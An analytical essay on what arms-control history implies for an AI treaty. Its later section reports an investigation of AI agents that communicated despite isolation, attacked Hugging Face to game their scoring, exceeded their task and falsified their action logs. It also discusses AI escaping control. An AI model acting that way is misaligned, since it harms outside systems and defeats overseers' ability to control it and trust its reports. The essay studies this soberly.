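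A country's estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of more than 80%.

Matching can account only for differences that researchers can see, and a country that secretly wants nuclear weapons has every reason to look like one that doesn't. Still, the hidden differences would have to be large to explain the whole result. Suppose the treaty has no effect, that countries which secretly want the bomb pursue it in 10% of years, and that other countries do so in 0.2%. To produce the two figures above, countries that want the bomb would have to make up about 66% of the non-members and 10% of the members, even after matching. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also suggest that only a large hidden bias could reverse their finding, though a smaller one could still account for part of it.

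American pressure could bias statistical estimates of how well the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works. The United States pressed its ally South Korea both to ratify the treaty and to give up its plans to obtain plutonium, so a statistical comparison may attribute to the treaty a change that resulted from the alliance.

There are also few cases to study, since only a handful of countries have built nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, and changing a few of those dates can alter the results. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that no statistical method can fully answer the question, because countries did not join the treaty at random.

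History counts against the claim that the treaty only screens for states that would have complied anyway. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that Iraq, Libya, Syria, Iran and North Korea all carried out suspicious nuclear work as members. These countries had nuclear ambitions, yet no country has built a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea left before it built one. A treaty can also restrain a later government that never chose to join, because new leaders who want a bomb must either hide the work from inspectors or expel them and alarm other countries.

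### Averaging 224 studies

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest statistical test, covering treaties of every kind. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured what treaties achieved. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

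Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that seemed able to improve treaties in those weaker fields. These findings fit Downs and colleagues' argument, since the victim of a violation can retaliate most easily in trade. But Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, rather than through slower legal processes. That is closer to how Chayes and Chayes describe compliance.

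The result on enforcement is suggestive, not firm. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman say only that enforcement "could" make treaties more effective. Governments may be more willing to accept penalties for breaking promises they already intend to keep. If so, treaties with penalties would work better even if the penalties had no effect.

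Critics can object to analysing such different treaties together. A tariff agreement aims to raise trade, which customs officers record every day, while a human rights treaty aims to reduce abuses that governments conceal. The team expected some of this difficulty, and its research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, provided for separate comparisons by field, type of enforcement, outcome measured, number of members and quality of study. Even so, a category such as "security" combines very different promises.

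The pooled studies also have the selection problem, which here can make treaties look worse than they are, because countries with the most serious problems may be the keenest to join. Members may also start recording abuses they used to ignore. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports the finding that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. Better records could produce the same pattern without any child being worse off.

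The most relevant precedents for a Chinese-American agreement on AI are also the hardest to study by comparing members with non-members. START had no comparable non-members, because only two countries had arsenals of that size, so this method can show little about the effects of such a treaty.

### Seventeen agreements, then none

Another approach is to count what governments have agreed to. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, has built a database of arms agreements made since 1817. According to *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the first release came in June 2024 and a larger one in June 2025. The researchers code each agreement using common definitions, recording details such as the weapons and facilities it limits. A separate dataset lists each means of verification, including who inspects, how much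 access they have and what triggers a visit.

In April 2026 about 60 people spent two days working with these data to draw lessons for AI. One team, Wan and colleagues, sorted 128 agreements into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, somebody has the right to check what states report. At the second, states only report on themselves. At the third, members can only raise concerns, and at the lowest there is no oversight. The team counted 17 new agreements at the highest level in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START.

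Chance alone is a poor explanation for why all 17 agreements date from the 1990s. If each had been equally likely to fall in either decade, the probability of that would be about one in 131,000. But many of the agreements followed from the end of the Cold War, so they were not independent of each other. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The count is consistent with that, but also with governments having already written the treaties they needed. For example, once they had a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors, they had no need to write another.

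A count of new agreements also misses growth in old ones. Since 1997, 133 countries have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, so some inspections expanded while the count of new agreements stayed at zero. That count also depends on how agreements are defined. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its members to accept the IAEA's inspections and the Additional Protocol, so other researchers might well have counted it.

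The inspectors were not always independent, although Wan and colleagues define the top level that way. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in the same database. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. About half of the other 38 worked the same way, and the rest used an international body.

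*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of checks, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically, using weights that the team chose and that users of its online tool can change. START came first with 58.69 and New START second with 56.84. Some lower rankings are odd. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scores 18.82, slightly above the Antarctic Treaty at 17.35, although the Antarctic Treaty lets members inspect every station on the continent at any time. The scores are also based on the treaties' text, so they don't reflect that inspections under New START stopped in 2020.

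*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined whether features of treaties explain why states sign them but then fail to ratify. It found no statistically significant effect from dispute procedures, the number of parties or the number of verification mechanisms. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer missing ratifications. Before signature, negotiators usually drop provisions that a parliament or a rival would reject, so this result does not show that they can demand any inspections they like. The team suspects that domestic politics, such as the two-thirds vote required in the US Senate, decides whether states ratify, but its data do not measure this.

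### From old treaties to a new one on AI

Governments that joined a treaty like MIRI's draft would give up something they expect to be very valuable, which would make the treaty extremely deep in Downs and colleagues' sense. By their reasoning, it would need stronger penalties than most arms treaties have had, and Hoffman and colleagues' result on enforcement supports the same conclusion. Shallow agreements on AI would probably attract many signatures and good compliance, but this would be only weak evidence that a deeper one could work.

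The exception is a government that comes to fear superintelligence as a threat to itself. It would lose little by obeying the limit, so the treaty would need less enforcement than its terms suggest. The average effect of past treaties cannot be used to predict how many governments will think this way.

The speed of AI development makes the older figures even less useful. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws a comparison with the chemical weapons rules of 1997, which still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed. AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so a treaty would need inspection rules that members could keep revising. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate averages over decades in which governments had time to build up safeguards and repair them after Iraq, whereas an AI treaty might have to work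 within its first few years.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless think the record supports creating a new international inspectorate to monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud computing continuously. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a sensible response to the problem of challenge inspections that nobody has requested. But the database only records how often states accepted particular arrangements, which doesn't show whether those arrangements restrained them.

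How often states have agreed to something in the past is also a poor guide to what they will accept next. In 1985, no treaty let American and Soviet inspectors routinely visit each other's missile bases, but the two governments signed one that did in 1987.

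## Does order depend on states or on the technology?

The missiles were much the same in 1987 as in 1985, but Soviet leaders had come to accept inspectors. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), the American political scientist Jervis concluded that arms control in general owed its success more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to technological breakthroughs or shifts in the balance of power.

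Taken further than Jervis takes it, this thought becomes an objection to judging an AI treaty by comparing AI with uranium or missiles:

1. A treaty reaches a technology only through states, which have to make companies, armed forces and citizens obey it.
2. Past limits held where states wanted them and had the power to impose them.
3. The features of a technology therefore neither secure control nor rule it out.
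4. So the success of earlier treaties carries over to AI only if the same will and power exist.

People can draw opposite conclusions from this. The hopeful one is that AI becomes governable as soon as Washington and Beijing choose to govern it, and it hardly matters that software is easy to copy. The bleak one is that the two governments will not choose to, or will soon be unable to because they have lost control of companies and AI systems. An election or a frightening accident might make them willing to act, but a loss of power could be permanent.

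Treaties work through states in law, and mostly in practice too. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, for example, but it was the Chinese government that closed the plants.

The historical record gives much weaker support for the claim about technology. If every successful limit had willing and capable states behind it, then will and power are necessary, but they may not be enough. Success may also depend on the technology itself.

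### Where the two explanations disagree

The table compares twelve limits, or attempts at limits, on the two questions that separate the explanations.

| Limit | Did the states that mattered want it, and could they impose it? | Could others see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Fairly easily, since few plants existed | Never agreed |
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Held |
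| Underground nuclear tests, 1963 | Disputed | Often not | Left out |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | No | No | Broken in secret |
| Biological weapons, most other members | Yes | No | Mostly held, as far as anyone knows |
| Declared chemical stockpiles | Yes | Yes, with inspectors | Destroyed |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Yes | Mostly held |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Not before somebody used one | Held |
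| North Korea in the NPT | No | Yes | Broken |
| New START until 2023 | Yes | Yes | Held |
| New START in 2026 | No | Yes | Lapsed |
| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No binding limit |

The two questions have different answers in five rows, and in all five the outcome matches whether governments were willing, not whether the technology was visible. The limits failed for North Korea, the Baruch Plan and New START in 2026, where the technology was visible but a government was unwilling. The limits on blinding lasers and on most countries' biological weapons seem to have held, with willing governments and a hidden technology.

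That is good evidence for half of the claim about technology, that being easy to see does not ensure a technology will be controlled. The other half, that a hidden technology can still be controlled, rests on two weapons that most generals thought they could do without, and few governments think they can do without AI.

The ratings of what states wanted also depend partly on the results. Outsiders infer what a government wanted largely from what it did, so a limit that failed tends to look unwanted afterwards. Some cases have separate evidence, such as Stalin's order for a crash bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan, but most governments leave less of it.

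The biggest gap in the table is that it contains no technology that governments valued highly, clearly wanted to limit and could not observe. Underground nuclear testing comes closest, and governments left it out of the 1963 treaty. Governments seldom sign limits they cannot check, so there are few cases that could show whether such limits fail.

### What the comparisons can separate

New START is the best evidence that order depends on states, because the technology hardly changed. Inspectors could count warheads in 2026 by the same methods as in 2011, but the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal had changed the treaty's value to each side. The case shows that arms control can fail even when inspectors can count the weapons. It does not show that inspection had become irrelevant, since Russia stopped it partly because of its risks.

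The test-ban talks of 1963 come close to the reverse experiment, because the same three governments discussed nuclear tests in different places in the same summer. Within three weeks they agreed to ban the tests that instruments could detect from abroad, but not underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The two kinds of test also differed in other ways. Fallout from tests in the air had frightened the public in many countries, and underground testing let weapon designers keep working, so the governments may have wanted the two bans to different degrees.

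The biological and chemical weapons bans have similar aims but cover different technologies. Only the chemical ban has inspectors. This may be because germs are harder to track than chemicals, but the two treaties also differ in their timing and in how useful generals thought the weapons were. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had routine inspections, so the comparison cannot show how well such inspections would have worked.

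This problem affects research on treaties generally. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, point out that international institutions rarely, if ever, change while everything else stays constant. They suggest studying periods when the surrounding conditions changed quickly and the institution did not. New START went through such a period after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Inspections never resumed and Russia stopped sending data, but Russia and the United States both said they kept to the numerical limits until the treaty expired in 2026. The inspections, which required each country to trust the other's visitors, failed years before the limits, which each country could follow on its own.

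### Gray's paradox

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray offers a harsher explanation of the same record. He examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear agreements since 1969, and concluded that arms control has never worked because it cannot. He argues that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in serious limits on their weapons. Agreements are therefore either impossible or unimportant, and their success or failure reflects relations between the countries without influencing them.

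In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) quotes Gray's saying that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France, but has no use for one. It might want one with Russia or China, but Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, thinks both want to overturn the international order it wants to preserve. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg is vice president, adds that a government attached to the process of arms control is slow to act on violations. The INF Treaty gives this some support, since the United States accused Russia of a breach in 2014 but stayed in the treaty for another five years.

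Gray's theory fits the burst of inspected agreements in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended, but it fits other periods less well. The superpowers banned most nuclear tests less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and they limited launchers in 1972 while the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Gray could call those agreements unimportant, and the second did let warhead numbers grow by thousands, but the theory is testable only if it defines in advance which agreements count as important. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles when relations were improving but the two countries still aimed thousands of warheads at each other.

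Jervis has the better answer to the paradox. Enemies almost always share some military interests, because a war neither side wants can leave both worse off. Even in the Second World War the combatants largely refrained from using poison gas in battle, though Jervis allows that some may have misjudged their own interests. Two countries can therefore agree on a limit without liking each other or having the same reason for wanting it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements served several aims at once, citing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Supporters of that treaty variously hoped for disarmament, stability and military advantage. Trachtenberg cites the same treaty as proof of failure, because the Soviet Union used it to hold back American technology and then built more missiles. The dispute is partly about whether a treaty has to change a rival's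 goals to be worth having.

AI strengthens the paradox because a lead in AI may be worth more than a lead in missiles, so rivals have more to lose by stopping. But it also weakens the paradox, since some of the danger would come from the systems themselves. A superintelligence that escaped control in California would threaten China as well as the United States. The two governments would share an interest in preventing that however bad their relations were, but this interest would influence them only if they believed in the danger.

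### Power and institutions

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) raises a similar doubt about all international institutions. It argues that states can never be certain of each other's intentions and that no higher authority protects them. They may cooperate, but they keep watching who is getting stronger. The rules they write reflect the distribution of power, and institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". On this view, an AI treaty would record whatever the United States and China were already prepared to do, and would stop working when the balance of power between them shifted.

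Keohane and Martin reply that institutions matter in combination with power. They claim only that NATO made a difference to peace in Europe under the conditions of the time, not that it would have kept the peace under any conditions. They also ask why governments would commit money and prestige to institutions that have no effect. Such spending does not prove that an institution works, since governments also pay for things that merely look good. Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would weaken once the Soviet threat was gone, but by 1995 both were taking in new members. Ruggie (1995) adds that American leaders after the Second World War pursued institutional aims as well as power, against the advice of realists.

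Keohane and Martin cite the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who found that compliance with rules against dumping oil at sea depended on the kind of rule. Rules on which tanks a ship must have sharply reduced deliberate discharges, because a port inspector can check a ship's tanks more easily than anyone can catch a captain pumping out oil in mid-ocean at night. Negotiators made breaches easier to see by regulating a different part of the ship, while the technology and the aim stayed the same. MIRI's draft treaty attempts something similar by relying on counts of chips instead of judgments about what an AI model might do.

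The liberal reply may be weakest in the case of AI. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions cannot help if there are only two states and their interests conflict completely. Relative gains, meaning who gains more, matter less when there are many states or when everyone stands to gain a great deal. Frontier AI is largely a contest between two countries, and Trump says the leader "wins". If both governments saw it purely as a contest with one winner, liberals and realists would both predict that institutions could not help.

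### Eighteen days in June

This assumes that governments could impose a limit on AI companies if they wanted one. The clearest test of this so far came in June 2026.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on computer security. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing it.

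Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and argues that a narrow weakness in the safeguards was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The company withdrew it immediately once it was legally ordered to.

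The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique that had prompted the order. It also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes.

This is strong evidence that Washington can make a leading AI company obey, but weaker evidence that it can control what AI is able to do. Anthropic ran the models on computers where it could cut off access. If it had published the weights, no order could have recalled them. The order also left the company free to train new models. According to Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same software flaws that had worried the government. Anthropic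 had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it was right, the order removed two products from the market and left the ability to find those flaws widely available.

Enforcing a treaty would also be harder than issuing this order. The government acted alone, against one company, to keep a technology from foreigners. An AI treaty might require the government to restrain all its AI companies for years, partly to reassure a rival state.

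### Companies with the power of states

*The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) predicted that for at least the next few years a handful of businesses would largely determine the course of AI, whatever officials in Brussels or Washington did. Suleyman was then running an AI company. The paper concluded that AI companies should attend summits and sign agreements alongside governments. The order of June 2026 counts against the claim that companies would set the course regardless of what officials did. But the forecast was about the direction of the technology, and there it has done better, since companies still mostly decide which models to build and when.

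*Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) suggests that the most important division over AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or rich and poor countries. Chesterman compares the technology giants to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of world trade and had its own army. He grants that today's companies may lack that economic and military weight, but thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. The comparison also complicates his argument, because the British government took over the Company's territories in 1858, which shows that a state can tolerate a very powerful company for a long time and still be able to take it over.

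Chesterman also gives evidence that AI expertise has moved into companies. In the data he cites, about 20% of new AI PhDs went into industry two decades ago, and around 70% do now. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Governments that depend on AI companies to explain the companies' own models may miss violations, or may overreact, as Anthropic says the US government did in June. This dependence is a real loss of power, but a government that wanted a strong inspectorate could reverse much of it by paying to hire people away from the companies.

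Other apparent signs of weakness reflect a reluctance to regulate. Chesterman says that most governments outside the EU have avoided new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Such governments can regulate but have decided that they would lose too much by doing so. They would lose less if their rivals accepted the same rules, which is the usual reason for making a treaty.

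Bremmer and Suleyman expected China to keep more control over its AI companies than Western governments would, because it has integrated them into the state. Chesterman likewise notes the counterargument that some authoritarian governments use technology companies to strengthen their own power. Beijing can still miss violations, as it did when small Chinese foam makers used banned CFC-11 for years before the government stopped them. But a few companies with large data centres are much easier to supervise than scattered foam makers.

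### When the company is not in control either

A state can force a company to promise that its AI systems will obey a rule, but whether the systems obey depends on the company's control over them. In July 2026, OpenAI lost much of its control over its systems.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep separate from each other. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator, about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they began looking together for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face, seemingly mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR found that some joined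 in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found some falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. These findings are limited because the three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the reading, and lacked some of the agents' messages. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

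Nobody at OpenAI had ordered the attack. People have broken treaty rules before, as the foam makers in China did, but they knew whom they were hiding from and could be fined or jailed. If the US government had promised another government that no American AI would attack foreign computers, OpenAI would have had to keep that promise, but it did not know about its software's attack. The US government would have been in breach through no decision of its own.

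The agents still needed OpenAI's computers to run, however. The incident therefore weakens the case for treaties on how AI systems behave more than the case for treaties that limit computing power. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without trusting an agent's account of itself. That advantage would shrink if agents learned to obtain computing power elsewhere or to falsify the readings inspectors rely on.

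### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use their AI agents to enforce treaties, by building them to carry out instructions except where doing so would violate a named treaty. If two governments agreed that their agents must not attack each other's power grids, an agent would refuse an official's order to carry out such an attack.

The proposal rests on the same premise as the state-agency objection, that agreements on advanced AI need either more willing states or states better able to make and trust commitments, and that willingness is difficult to change. It therefore focuses on improving the ability. In the two-state example, the other side's chance of noticing a breach, q, would matter less if the agents made most breaches impossible. Inspectors might also need to see less of what a government does with its agents, which would ease Coe and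 Vaynman's problem of exposed secrets.

But each side would have to know that the other's agents follow the treaty and that none are hidden. A government could show inspectors a model that obeys the treaty and secretly run a different one, much as the owner of a "smart" missile could change its software after an inspection. Detecting this would require checks on the computers themselves. Designing agents to follow the treaty reduces the need to watch what known agents do, but does little to help find hidden ones.

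Reliability is another difficulty. Suppose that a state runs 1,200 agents and that each independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the treaty on a given day. The chance that at least one breaks it that day is

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%.

Real agents would not fail independently. In the July incident, agents shared ideas and divided up the work, so one agent's failure could spread to hundreds. The incident shows that an agent can recognise a limit on its task and ignore it. It does not prove that the idea would fail, because nobody had built those agents to follow a treaty.

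The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not have covered OpenAI's. It sets aside private companies' agents, though it calls them a critical question. It also leaves governments with the hardest decision, which is whether to build agents that might disobey them in a crisis. The governments most likely to accept that are those that already intend to keep the treaty.

### The price of an agreement

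The evidence fits a middle position better than either extreme. The technology determines how serious the drawbacks of an agreement are, and states decide whether to accept them. These drawbacks include the secrets that inspectors see, the benefits that a country gives up, and the risk that somebody cheats undetected. This is close to Vaynman and Volpe's view that technology makes some agreements harder without determining the outcome.

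The two-state example can make the idea more exact. A state gets R each year if both sides keep the limit and P if neither does. If δ is the weight it gives to next year, the most it would pay in total for an agreement is

(R − P)/(1 − δ).

Suppose δ is 0.8, P is 2, and an agreement checked by satellites lowers each state's payoff by 1, while one that requires inspectors close to military secrets lowers it by 8. This leaves aside whether the checks are good enough to deter cheating.

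| Value of mutual restraint (R) | Most the state would pay | Accepts a price of 1? | Accepts a price of 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.5 | No | No |
| 3 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 3.8 | 9 | Yes | Yes |

A government in the bottom row accepts intrusive inspections, as Moscow did in 1987. A government in the top row refuses even an agreement that would require little of it, a position that resembles Washington's attitude to New START in 2026. Technology affects the outcome only in the middle row. The 1963 test ban looks like such a case, because governments accepted the part that was easy to check and rejected the rest.

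The middle position could become as hard to test as Gray's paradox, since anyone can explain a success or failure afterward by whether states were willing to accept the burden of checking. But it does predict that the same governments will agree to more if their means of checking improve, as the superpowers did between 1964 and 1972. It also predicts that a limit will fail if the means of checking stay the same and one government loses interest, as happened with New START. A clear counterexample would be a limit that was burdensome to check, mattered to the armed forces, and held for decades between governments that hardly cared about it. None of the cases in the table fits that description.

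The sacrifice a treaty requires and states' willingness to make it also affect each other. Giving up a more useful weapon is a greater sacrifice, and a new leader may decide, as Gorbachev did, that some secrets are not worth protecting. States can also reduce the sacrifice, as the Americans did with their sensor for the INF Treaty. The United States began flying spy satellites around 1960 to find Soviet missiles, and twelve years later SALT I relied on them for verification. Systems that Washington builds to track chips for its export controls could also help verify a treaty, even if the officials who build them don't want one.

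The hopeful reading fails if controlling AI comes to require more than any state can do. Two governments might want to stop a dangerous kind of AI and still be unable to, once the weights were on thousands of private computers or a small laboratory could train such a system with ordinary chips. Better algorithms make this more likely, and in Gan's model a growing supply of chips makes even a pause between willing governments more expensive to monitor each month. In 2026, checking a limit on large training runs mainly requires states to let foreign inspectors into a known set of data centres. Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to that, but both could still order it.
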